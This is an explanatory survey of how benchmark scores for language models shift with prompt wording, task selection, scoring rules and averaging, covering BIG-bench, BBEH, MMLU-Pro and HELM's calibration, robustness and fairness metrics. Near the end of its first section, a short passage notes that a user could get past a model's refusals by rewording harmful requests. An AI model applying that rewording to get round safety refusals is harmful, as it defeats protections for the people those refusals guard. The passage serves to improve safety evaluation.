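# Robustness of language model evaluation under distribution shift and prompt variation

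## What besides the model can change a benchmark score?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it produces answers, summaries or computer code by choosing one token after another. Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single percentage. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

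A benchmark score is robust if it stays the same when something other than the model changes. Prompt variation is a change in how the same questions are worded or laid out. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives later, such as questions from a different source. A score can also change by chance, because the test contained easy questions or because the model, which usually picks its tokens partly at random, produced more correct answers.

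### From item to score

An evaluation harness is the software that produces a model's benchmark score by building the prompts, querying the model and scoring its answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the widely used harness lm-eval, describe how it works in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The harness inserts each item, a test question with its correct answer, into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout that all the items share. It may put a few solved examples before the item, a practice called few-shot prompting. Then it runs the model, scores each answer and averages the scores. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of many harnesses, describes the same stages.

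Take an item with four options: which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis, with oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium to choose from. In the "cloze" layout the model receives only this:

```
Question: Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis?
Answer:
```

In the layout that MMLU made standard it receives the options too:

```
Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
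B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

In both cases the harness can score the item without having the model generate any text. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible continuations and takes the most likely one as the answer. In the cloze layout the continuations are the names of the four gases, which the prompt doesn't list. In the lettered layout they are A, B, C and D, so the model has to identify the right gas and also match it to its letter. A model with little training on lettered options can therefore fail an item in the lettered layout that it passes in the cloze layout.

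The arithmetic behind "likeliest" involves a choice as well. The probability of an answer *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or in logarithms:

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log p(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₀*, …, *yᵢ₋₁*)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less probable. Suppose that, in the cloze layout, a model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.38, "carbon" 0.40, and "dioxide" 0.90 after "carbon". The correct answer, "carbon dioxide", then has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, so the harness marks the model wrong. If the harness divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens, "carbon dioxide" gets a geometric mean of 0.60 per token against 0.38 for "oxygen", and the same model is marked right. Biderman and colleagues list several such corrections, including division by length in bytes.

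The harness can also let the model write freely and then search the reply for an answer. One model might reply "B", another "(b)", and a third "Carbon dioxide, because plants need the carbon". If the search pattern accepts only a capital letter, the third reply is marked wrong even though it is correct. The score then reflects both knowledge and the ability to follow a format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark designers to test for this confusion separately. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts answer extraction and normalisation (such as treating "1,000" and "1000" as equal) as part of the definition of the benchmark. That seems right, because two teams that use the same questions but different extraction rules have not run the same test.

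A benchmark score also depends on how results are averaged. Suppose a model answers half of 300 law items correctly and 90% of 100 physics items. Its score is 60% if averaged over all items and 70% if averaged over the two subjects. The official MMLU script averages over items, according to Biderman and colleagues, but reports of MMLU scores often omit the averaging method.

### Four sources of change

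Now hold the scoring rules and the averaging fixed. The score of one and the same model can still move for four reasons.

The most visible factor is the prompt. An evaluator may reword the instruction, add a line break or swap the solved examples. A controlled change like this is called a perturbation, and the interesting perturbations are those that preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change under meaning-preserving perturbations.

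A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions that it could equally have included. On that view, a score is an estimate with a margin of error. For *n* independent questions marked right or wrong and an observed score *s*, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). A score of 70% therefore has a 95% interval of about nine points either way on 100 questions, and about 0.9 points either way on 10,000.

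A bigger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its authors choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME questions, however many of them, would not predict performance on problems with large and awkward numbers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the American standards agency in February 2026, draws a related line between benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of questions similar to them. Generalised accuracy has wider error bars because it allows for the draw of items. Neither figure covers questions of a dissimilar kind, and that is where distribution shift begins. (Since stronger models tend to score higher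 everywhere, researchers also use effective robustness, which is performance under shift beyond what the ordinary score would predict.)

Last comes the randomness of the model's own output. Most systems sample each token from the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far they stray from the likeliest one. A model may thus answer the same prompt correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Miller writes the score on an item as *x* + *ε*, where *x* is the model's average score on that item and *ε* is the chance deviation in one answer. If the evaluator asks every item *K* times, the variance of the benchmark score is

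(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n*

where *σ*² is the variance of *ε* for a given item. Repetition shrinks only the second term; the first, which comes from the choice of items, stays as it was. Setting the temperature to zero looks like a cheaper cure, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the behaviour under test. A model that picks the right option 60% of the time at the normal setting will, if that option is its likeliest token, pick it every time at zero.

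In a study of prompt variation, each new prompt matches one in the original test in content and correct answer, so a change in the score must come from the wording or from chance. In a study of distribution shift, the questions themselves differ, so a lower score may just mean that the new ones are harder.

Distribution shift and prompt variation often occur together in practice. People who use a customer-service system ask about things that no benchmark author thought of, and they also write in fragments, misspell words and leave out context. A misspelled benchmark question counts as a meaning-preserving perturbation, but a month of misspelled customer messages is also a shift away from edited exam prose. The possible wordings of a question also form a population. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's success on a question as a probability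 over "reasonable formulations" of it, so somebody has to decide which formulations are reasonable. If another language model writes the paraphrases, a steady score across them is good evidence about how the model handles paraphrases of that sort, but weaker evidence about how it handles customers' wording.

### Measuring the movement

The usual measures all start from a grid with one row per item and one column per prompt. Here a model answers four items under four wordings, and 1 marks a correct answer.

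| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **75%** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Nine of the sixteen cells hold a 1, so the mean over prompts is 9/16, or 56.25%. The best prompt gives 75% and the worst 50%, so the spread, which is the difference between them, is 25 points. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items answered correctly under every variant tested. Here it is 25%, because only item A of the four qualifies.

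Worst-case accuracy can be far lower than the score under the worst prompt, though the two are easy to confuse. Prompts 2 and 3 both score 50%, but the model solves A and C under prompt 2 and A and D under prompt 3. The column totals don't show this difference. A second model might solve A and B under all four prompts, C under prompt 1 only, and D never. Its column scores would also be 75%, 50%, 50% and 50%, so its mean and spread would equal the first model's, but its worst-case accuracy would be 50%, twice as high. Because of such differences, Faghih and colleagues look at each question across its wordings before averaging. They also measure the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording, which is 75% for both of these models.

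Output consistency is the share of items that receive the same answer, right or wrong, under every variant. Computing it requires the recorded answers, because the grid shows only whether each answer was correct. Item A is consistent, since the model chose its one correct option every time. Items C and D are inconsistent, since each received both right and wrong answers. Item B received four wrong answers, which may have been "nitrogen" every time, or "nitrogen" twice and "helium" twice. Output consistency is therefore 50% if the answers to item B were all the same and 25% if they were not. High consistency does not prove quality, since a model that repeated the same wrong answer across all wordings of each item would have an output consistency of 100% and an accuracy of zero. When a perturbation reorders the options, answers must be compared by their content, because the letters attached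 to them change.

Chance also affects the results in the grid when each cell holds only one run. Suppose the model has a 70% probability of answering item D correctly, whatever the wording. In four tries, it would fail exactly once about 41% of the time, and the row for D would look as it does above even with no prompt sensitivity. For this reason, Romanou and colleagues, who split the variance in such a grid into an item part and a prompt part, treat the prompt part as an upper bound when they have a single run. To separate prompt sensitivity from chance, an evaluator has to run each wording several times and check whether answers to different wordings disagree more often than repeated answers to the same wording.

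Changing the prompt or the test items can also change how models rank against each other. Ranking stability is the degree to which their order stays the same. If one model scored 75% under prompt 1 and 50% under prompt 2, while a rival scored 50% and 75%, the first model would win by 25 points under prompt 1 and lose by 25 under prompt 2. For longer lists of models, a common measure is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

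Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) explain in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that how certain a ranking looks depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. The average gap between two models stays the same, but the analyst measures how much it varies from prompt to prompt to judge whether it would hold on new prompts, and how much it varies from subject to subject to judge whether it would hold on new subjects. A lead can therefore be secure for new prompts but doubtful for new subjects.

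### What depends on the score

Which cells of the grid matter most to a company choosing a model depends on the job. If software can check each answer and try again with another wording, the share of items solved under at least one wording matters most. If a customer asks once, in whatever words come to mind, and acts on the reply, worst-case accuracy is more relevant. The choice of prompt also depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, recommends using the same scoring criteria for every model but allows prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The guidance also recommends that test conditions resemble actual use as far as is practical. A company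 that has already chosen its prompt would do best to test with it.

Prompt choice can distort claims of progress more easily, because the people who make them often choose the prompt. Biderman and colleagues point out that developers use evaluations as advertisements and have reason to pick prompts that raise their models' scores. In the grid above, a developer could report 75% for a new model, compare it with a rival's 60% under another prompt, and announce a 15-point gain that might disappear if both models were tested with prompt 3. Readers cannot check for this without the prompt template and the scoring code. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

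Regulators now rely on such tests too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety evaluations to show internal validity (the result reflects the ability under test rather than a quirk of the set-up), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Prompt sensitivity can undermine all three, and the harm depends on the purpose of the test. When evaluators look for a dangerous skill, the risk is that a low score will falsely reassure them. Someone who tried only prompt 2 would report 50% for a model that can solve 75% of the items under at least one wording, and a malicious user could search for the wordings that work. Now suppose the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a 1 in the grid stands for a refusal. The mean refusal rate would be 56.25%, but the model would refuse all four wordings of only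 one request in four, so a user could get past its refusals on the rest by rewording the request.

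## How do large task suites test generalisation?

A task suite is a benchmark made of many different tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, sorting words or tracking objects as they change hands. Designers vary the tasks because even a thousand more questions from the same exam would reveal little about how a model handles other kinds of question. The harness scores each task and combines the scores into an aggregate. The designers treat the tasks as a sample, much as Miller treats single items. If a model does well on many unlike tasks that nobody prepared it for, they infer that it will probably do well on tasks outside the suite.

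### When the inference holds

Suppose a designer wants to estimate a model's average score over some broad population of tasks and has tested *m* of them. Each task's score differs from that average for reasons of its own, with variance *s*². All the tested tasks may also differ from it together, because of some feature that the suite has and the wider population lacks. Call the variance of that shared error *b*². The variance of the estimate is then

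*b*² + *s*²/*m*

If task-specific error has a standard deviation *s* of 15 points and the error shared across tasks has a standard deviation *b* of 5 points, the standard error of the mean score is 6.0 points with 20 tasks and 5.1 points with 200. Using ten times as many tasks reduces the standard error by less than one point because the shared error doesn't average out.

A shared format is one source of error across tasks. If every task is multiple-choice, a model that is good at eliminating options scores higher on all of them, but it loses that advantage when users ask open questions. Training on similar tasks is another source, because it gives a model practice that it won't have had for a new kind of task. This is true even without contamination, in which the model has seen the test items themselves (discussed later).

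Correlation between tasks is harder to interpret. If models that do well on one task also do well on another, the first score predicts the second, but the two together provide less information than two independent tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 77 models on seven benchmarks in which a single statistical component accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such components mostly reflect model size. Bigger models do better on nearly every task, so a suite can predict how the next bigger model will do without having identified any general reasoning ability. This prediction is least reliable for a small model trained heavily on a few skills.

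Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, tested how well known benchmark results predict missing ones. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a very large task suite, covering six model families. They then trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, model size, task and number of solved examples in the prompt. When they hid results at random, the network explained over 95% of the variance in the hidden scores. That test was fairly easy, because the training data often included the same model's score on the same task with one more or one fewer example. When they hid every result of certain families on certain tasks, the figure fell to 86%, which is still high, but the network still had other families' results on those tasks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that scores can be predicted on tasks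 other models have tried than on tasks no model has tried.

### BIG-bench

Srivastava and colleagues introduced BIG-bench in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). According to Kearns, 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks, which range from physics and logic puzzles to tests of social bias. Contributors submitted tasks through GitHub, where reviewers discussed them before accepting them. Human raters also attempted the tasks to provide a baseline.

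Most of the tasks are JSON tasks, files that list inputs and correct answers for the harness to insert into a prompt. The rest are programmatic tasks, short programs that can query the model several times and score the whole exchange. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) counts 170 JSON tasks in a 212-task version of the suite. The contributions were uneven, and the paper's filtering shows that 53 of the 127 JSON tasks without subtasks had fewer than 150 examples.

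Averaging raw scores over such a mixture would be misleading, since guessing earns 50% on a yes/no task and 10% on a task with ten options. BIG-bench therefore rescales each score before averaging. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula:

normalised score = (raw − low) / (high − low)

Here *low* and *high* are reference scores for the task. If *low* is the chance level and *high* is 100%, a raw score of 60% becomes 20% on the yes/no task and about 56% on the ten-option task. A raw score of 45% on the yes/no task becomes −10%. Rescaling also changes prompt sensitivity, since a new wording that adds five raw points adds ten normalised points on the yes/no task but only 5.6 on the ten-option task. The aggregate can therefore react most strongly to prompt effects on the tasks with the fewest options. Ranking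 the models on each task and combining the ranks would remove the need to choose reference scores, but it would also discard the distances between models.

BIG-bench also measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On multiple-choice tasks, the probability a model assigns to each option serves as its confidence. The Brier score squares the difference between each option's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives ten answers with 80% confidence and gets six right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points. Srivastava and colleagues found that both accuracy and calibration improved with model size but remained poor in absolute terms.

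Phrasing could also decide whether a model seemed able to do a task at all. In a task on cause and effect, models did far better when the harness compared the probabilities of two complete sentences, each asserting one direction of causation, than when the prompt listed two events and asked which had caused the other. Both versions require the same causal knowledge, but a suite that included only one of them would have supported a different conclusion about causal reasoning.

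### Harder successors

The best models soon outscored the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), released in 2022, contains 23 of the tasks on which they had not done so. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that each task also had to have at least 103 examples, a human baseline, no more than three subtasks, and either multiple-choice options or answers that software could match exactly. BBH has 6,511 questions in all, with at most 250 per subtask.

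Choosing tasks for their difficulty made BBH useful for tracking progress but less representative of BIG-bench. Ye and colleagues found that both BBH and BIG-bench Lite, a 24-task subset meant to reduce the compute needed for testing, were poor choices for predicting scores on the remaining tasks. Using random search, they found a subset one third the size of BBH that predicted these scores equally well.

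By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BBH. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) points to weaknesses in BBH that made high scores easier to reach. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, and some tasks allowed shortcuts. In the task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, for example, three line commands always meant a triangle. The new suite, BBEH, replaces each task with a harder one that requires a similar skill. It has 200 questions in every task but one, and its inputs are about six times as long as BBH's.

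BIG-Bench Extra Hard revised each task until two reference models, both from Google's Gemini family, scored below 70%. For the task on Boolean expressions (combinations of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not"), longer expressions did not make the task harder, because a model wrote a line of Python that computed the answer. Replacing some of the truth values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" stopped this shortcut from working.

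The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8% on BBEH. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the best of those tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8%. High scores on BBH evidently did not carry over to harder tasks in the same areas. The size of the drop is weaker evidence about generalisation, because the designers kept changing the tasks until models failed them.

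The averaging method also makes the fall look bigger. Kazemi and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which punishes uneven performance. For *n* tasks with percentage scores *a*₁ to *aₙ* it is

*n* / Σ 1/(*aᵢ* + 1)

where the added 1 prevents division by zero. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, averages about 35% over the 23 tasks by the ordinary mean, against 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the harmonic mean R1 scores 6.8% and Gemini 9.8%. R1 scored zero on two tasks, and those two supply about 59% of the sum in the denominator. Very low scores often had a mundane cause: Kazemi and colleagues traced most of the scores below chance to models that ran on until their output degenerated, leaving no answer to extract. The harmonic mean is a reasonable choice for a buyer who needs a model without weak spots. It also lets an output limit on two tasks reverse a ranking.

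Current figures for BBEH are scarce. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) describes even the strongest reasoning models' scores as modest. *ReSyn* (2026) reports 14.29% for a model with about seven billion parameters, but this is a plain accuracy and is not comparable with Gemini's 9.8%. Much stronger models have appeared since February 2025, so 44.8% is a historical result, not an upper limit.

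### Holding out whole kinds of task

BIG-bench and its successors contain no training set, and developers rarely disclose which tasks they trained a model on, so evaluators can't tell whether a task was new to the model. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) solved this by controlling the training tasks as well as the test tasks. Its collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each task with a written definition and a few examples. Wang, Mishra and colleagues set aside 12 of the types for testing, which contain 154 tasks (119 in English and 35 in other languages). They also removed from training any task that drew on the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test.

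Most answers are free text, so Super-NaturalInstructions scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer. The paper's model, Tk-Instruct, has 11 billion parameters and scored 62.0 on the unseen English tasks. OpenAI's InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 52.1, although nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its training data overlapped with the test. A model trained on the test tasks reached 74.3, an estimate of the upper limit.

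These scores need a baseline, because ROUGE-L gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. Copying the answer from a solved example in the prompt scored 28.5 on English tasks and 50.3 on tasks in other languages, where InstructGPT scored only 52.8.

Wang and colleagues found that the diversity of training tasks mattered more than the amount of data. Performance kept rising as they added tasks, but using more than 64 examples per task brought no further gain. This is good evidence that training on many kinds of task improves performance on new kinds.

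However, the held-out tasks used the same prompt layout as the training tasks. The team also trained three-billion-parameter versions on different layouts and tested them on prompts that contained only a task definition. The version trained on definitions alone scored 45.0, the one trained on definitions plus two examples scored 42.1, and the one trained on a single example without a definition scored 22.1. All three received the same information at test time, so the 23-point gap between the first and the last came from the training layout. The team suspected that unfamiliar prompts also explained the weak result of T0, an earlier instruction-following model, which scored 32.3 in English.

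### New instructions for the same tasks

Holding out instructions tests a different kind of generalisation from holding out tasks. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, studied models trained on tasks paired with written instructions. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions, then compared the models' scores on these with their scores on instructions from the training data. They used MMLU and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the change in score, in points, from the training instructions to the new ones.

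| Model | MMLU | Lite: question answering | Lite: yes/no | Lite: several classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Flan-T5-11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca-13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |

All five models lost points overall on the instructions written by students, but the size of the loss depended on the suite. On MMLU, four of the five models' scores changed by less than one point, so a test on MMLU alone would have made those four look robust. Sun and colleagues suggest that MMLU's uniform question format led the students to write instructions close to familiar ones, though across tasks they found only a weak link between an instruction's unfamiliarity and the loss (*p* = 0.08).

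The two sets of instructions differed in specificity as well as familiarity, since the old ones were general while the students wrote most of theirs for a particular task. A second experiment makes familiarity the likelier explanation. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5-11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one, as long as the familiar instruction called for the same form of answer. These are small models from 2023 or earlier, and their sensitivity may not carry over to current ones. The experiment still shows a gap in the suite's reasoning, because a model can succeed on a task it has never seen by recognising the instruction.

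### Fixing the prompt

Suites usually deal with prompt variation by fixing one prompt per task. In BIG-bench, the task's author writes the prompt. Super-NaturalInstructions uses the same layout for every task, by default the task definition followed by two examples. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) notes that BBH comes with three solved examples per task. Each example spells out its reasoning to get the model to reason before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting.

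Scores reported as BBH don't all come from the fixed prompt. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used a prompt containing only "Question:", the item and "Answer:". The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested over 4,500 downloadable models before it closed in 2025, presented the BBH tasks as multiple-choice questions and took the most probable letter as the answer, according to Kearns.

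In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to make the questions less sensitive to the prompt. They removed 5,886 questions from MMLU that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. They then added harder questions, mostly from science and engineering, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. Experts checked for wrong answer keys and for correct options marked as wrong. The final benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The standard prompt contains five solved examples with reasoning. The harness searches each reply for the chosen letter with two patterns and picks an option at random if both fail.

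Across 24 reasonable prompts, MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points and by 10.98 at most. MMLU-Pro scores typically varied by about 2 points and by 3.74 at most. Differences between models were also larger on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 9 points, compared with about 2 on MMLU. The typical prompt effect was therefore larger than the gap between these two models on MMLU, but much smaller than the gap on MMLU-Pro. The size of the prompt effect relative to the gap matters more for ranking stability than the smaller variation alone.

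It is unclear which change produced the improvement, because MMLU-Pro introduced them together. More options leave less room for lucky guesses, and cleaner items have fewer ambiguities that a new wording could affect. The 2-point figure also applies only to the kind of prompt variation tested. When GPT-4o was told to answer directly instead of reasoning first, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 72.6% to 53.5%, while its MMLU score fell by 1.5 points. Asking for reasoning changes neither the correct answer nor the information in the question, so it also counts as a prompt variation. MMLU-Pro scores are therefore steadier than MMLU scores under small changes of wording, but far more sensitive to whether the model is asked to reason first.

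### What the average hides

A steady aggregate can conceal large prompt effects, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. Here is an invented suite of four tasks under two prompts:

| Task | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Sarcasm | 75% | 55% | −20 |
| Dates | 50% | 58% | +8 |
| Translation errors | 65% | 57% | −8 |
| **Mean** | **57.5%** | **57.5%** | **0** |

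The aggregate score is the same under both prompts, but individual task scores changed by an average of 14 points. A developer who picked the better prompt for each task could report 64.5% without changing the model. The harmonic mean (here without the added 1) would rise from 54.3% to 57.4%, because prompt 2 raises the score on the weakest task. Reporting the mean absolute change per task would reveal these shifts, although chance alone also makes that figure greater than zero.

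T0++'s overall loss of 2.8 points combines a loss of 11.4 points on yes/no tasks with almost no change elsewhere. *ProSA* (2024) reports a similar contrast for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which was robust to rewording on a test of common sense but was more prompt-sensitive than any other model tested on a mathematics benchmark. Because sensitivity can vary this much between tasks, a single sensitivity figure for a model can be as misleading as a single accuracy figure.

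Suites are still the best way to find out that a model is strong at counting and weak at humour, and they let many research groups compare models on the same tasks. But covering many tasks limits how thoroughly each one can be tested. With 200 questions, a task score of 50% has a 95% interval of about seven percentage points either way. BBEH also has a small version with 20 questions per task, for which Kazemi and colleagues report only a pooled score. The interval for a single task there would be about 22 points either way. Running ten prompt templates on the full BBEH would take over 45,000 answers per model instead of about 4,500.

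Most suites therefore provide one template per task, and evaluators often record one answer per item. These results fill only one column of the earlier grid of items and prompts, so they cannot be used to compute spread, worst-case accuracy or output consistency.

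## How does HELM report robustness, fairness and calibration beside accuracy?

Task suites mostly report how often a model answers correctly, although BIG-bench also measured calibration on its multiple-choice tasks. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM in November 2022 to report several properties besides accuracy for the same questions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) presents HELM as a grid with scenarios as rows and metrics as columns. A scenario is a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering English questions about stories.

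### The grid

HELM has 16 core scenarios. Nine are question-answering datasets, including MMLU. In two others the model ranks search results, and in another two it summarises news articles. The remaining three involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative, detecting toxic comments and sorting miscellaneous texts into categories.

HELM's seven metrics are accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Bias means how unevenly the model's generated text mentions social groups or links them to stereotypes, and toxicity is how often an automatic detector flags that text. Accuracy is the usual score for each dataset, which can include partial credit for overlapping words.

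HELM fills 98 of the 112 cells in this grid. Six of the gaps are for calibration, robustness and fairness in the two summarisation scenarios. It is hard to say how a reference summary should change once someone has altered the news article. The other eight gaps are for bias and toxicity in four multiple-choice scenarios, where the model writes no text of its own.

Liang and colleagues chose the metrics by collecting desirable properties from the topics of AI conferences. They kept mainly those that an outsider can measure by sending prompts and reading the replies and their probabilities. They excluded privacy because measuring it requires knowing how developers built the model, and explainability because measuring it requires the model to have a specific structure. The list therefore depends on what access developers allow, and HELM lost one of its metrics when developers later restricted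 access.

HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same items with the same prompts, which normally included five solved examples. It used at most 1,000 items per test and ran each test three times with different solved examples. Earlier publications had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%. The evaluation took about 17.4 million queries.

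### Calibration and selective classification

HELM measures calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy described earlier. The harness sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The error is then

ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) · |accuracy*ₖ* − confidence*ₖ*|

where *nₖ* is the number of answers in bin *k* and *n* is the total. Since the bins are equally large, this is the plain average of the ten gaps. Take a simpler case with two bins, in which the model's average confidence is 0.6 and 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.5 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.15.

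Chance alone produces some calibration error. With 1,000 items in ten equal bins and a model that is right half the time, the accuracy in each bin has a standard error of five percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then have an expected calibration error of about 0.04, so differences of one or two hundredths between models mean little.

The formula also ignores whether each gap reflects overconfidence or underconfidence. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, got about 95% of the film reviews right but had a calibration error of 0.353. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.05 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. For a company that sends low-confidence answers to human reviewers, underconfidence causes unnecessary reviews, but overconfidence would be more dangerous because wrong answers could skip review.

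A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has almost no calibration error, but a user learns nothing about which answers to check. HELM therefore also measures selective classification. It computes accuracy on the fraction *C* of answers in which the model is most confident and treats the model as abstaining on the rest. HELM reports this accuracy for *C* = 0.1 and its average over all values of *C* from 0 to 1.

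Selective classification measures a model's accuracy on the answers it is most confident in. Suppose a model gives ten answers and, in order of falling confidence, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Its accuracy is 60% on all ten, 80% on the first five and 100% on the first one, and it averages about 81% over the ten possible cut-offs. Halving every confidence value would change the calibration error but not these figures, because they depend only on the order of the answers. Liang and colleagues found that many models could separate easy items from hard ones even when their raw probabilities were wrong.

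### Robustness

For robustness, HELM perturbs the items and takes the model's lowest score on each:

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ min*ᵥ* *s*(*i*, *v*)

where *s*(*i*, *v*) is the score on variant *v* of item *i*. This is the worst-case accuracy defined earlier, extended to answers that earn partial credit. The variants are mild and resemble ordinary carelessness, such as a common misspelling or a change of capital letters. Only the item changes. The instruction and layout around it stay the same, so the robustness score doesn't measure sensitivity to the prompt template.

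A model could pass this test while ignoring most of the item, since one that calls every film review negative will give the same answer however the words are spelled. HELM therefore adds contrast sets, which are items edited so that the correct answer changes. For example, changing "the plot was thin and I was bored" to "the plot was thin but I was never bored" would turn a negative review into a positive one. People have to write these edits by hand, whereas software can add typos to any dataset. Contrast sets existed for only two of the scenarios, film reviews (IMDB) and yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

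Contrast sets exposed weaknesses that the mild perturbations had missed. GLM, a model from Tsinghua University, had the highest accuracy on IMDB, at about 95.5%. Typos and similar changes lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points, while the contrast set lowered it to 86.9%. On BoolQ, the small model GPT-J had an accuracy of 55% and a robust accuracy of 3.6%. A model that always gave the same answer would have a robust accuracy of zero, because it would be wrong on either the original question or the edited one. GPT-J's result is close to that, which suggests that it mostly ignored the passage, although its 55% accuracy alone could have been mistaken for weak reading ability.

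### Fairness

One of HELM's two fairness measures is a counterfactual test of whether the model would answer correctly if the text came from, or was about, a member of another social group. Software rewrites Standard American English text to include features of African American English, or replaces words that indicate race or gender. HELM then takes the lowest score across the variants, as it does for robustness.

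HELM's fairness score is a worst-case accuracy, so it doesn't measure the gap between groups. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% under the substitutions and another's falls from 60% to 58%, the first gets the higher fairness score even though its accuracy fell by ten times as much. A reader interested in equal treatment also needs to know the size of the fall. Part of that fall may reflect sensitivity to any change of words, which an evaluator could check by swapping words unrelated to social groups.

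The other fairness measure compares accuracy between groups in datasets that label them. It uses real differences in what people write, whereas word substitution changes only the surface of one group's text. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment scenario, a model from Anthropic correctly classified 62.8% of comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7% of those that mentioned Muslims. Few datasets have these labels, so HELM could make this comparison for only a minority of scenarios.

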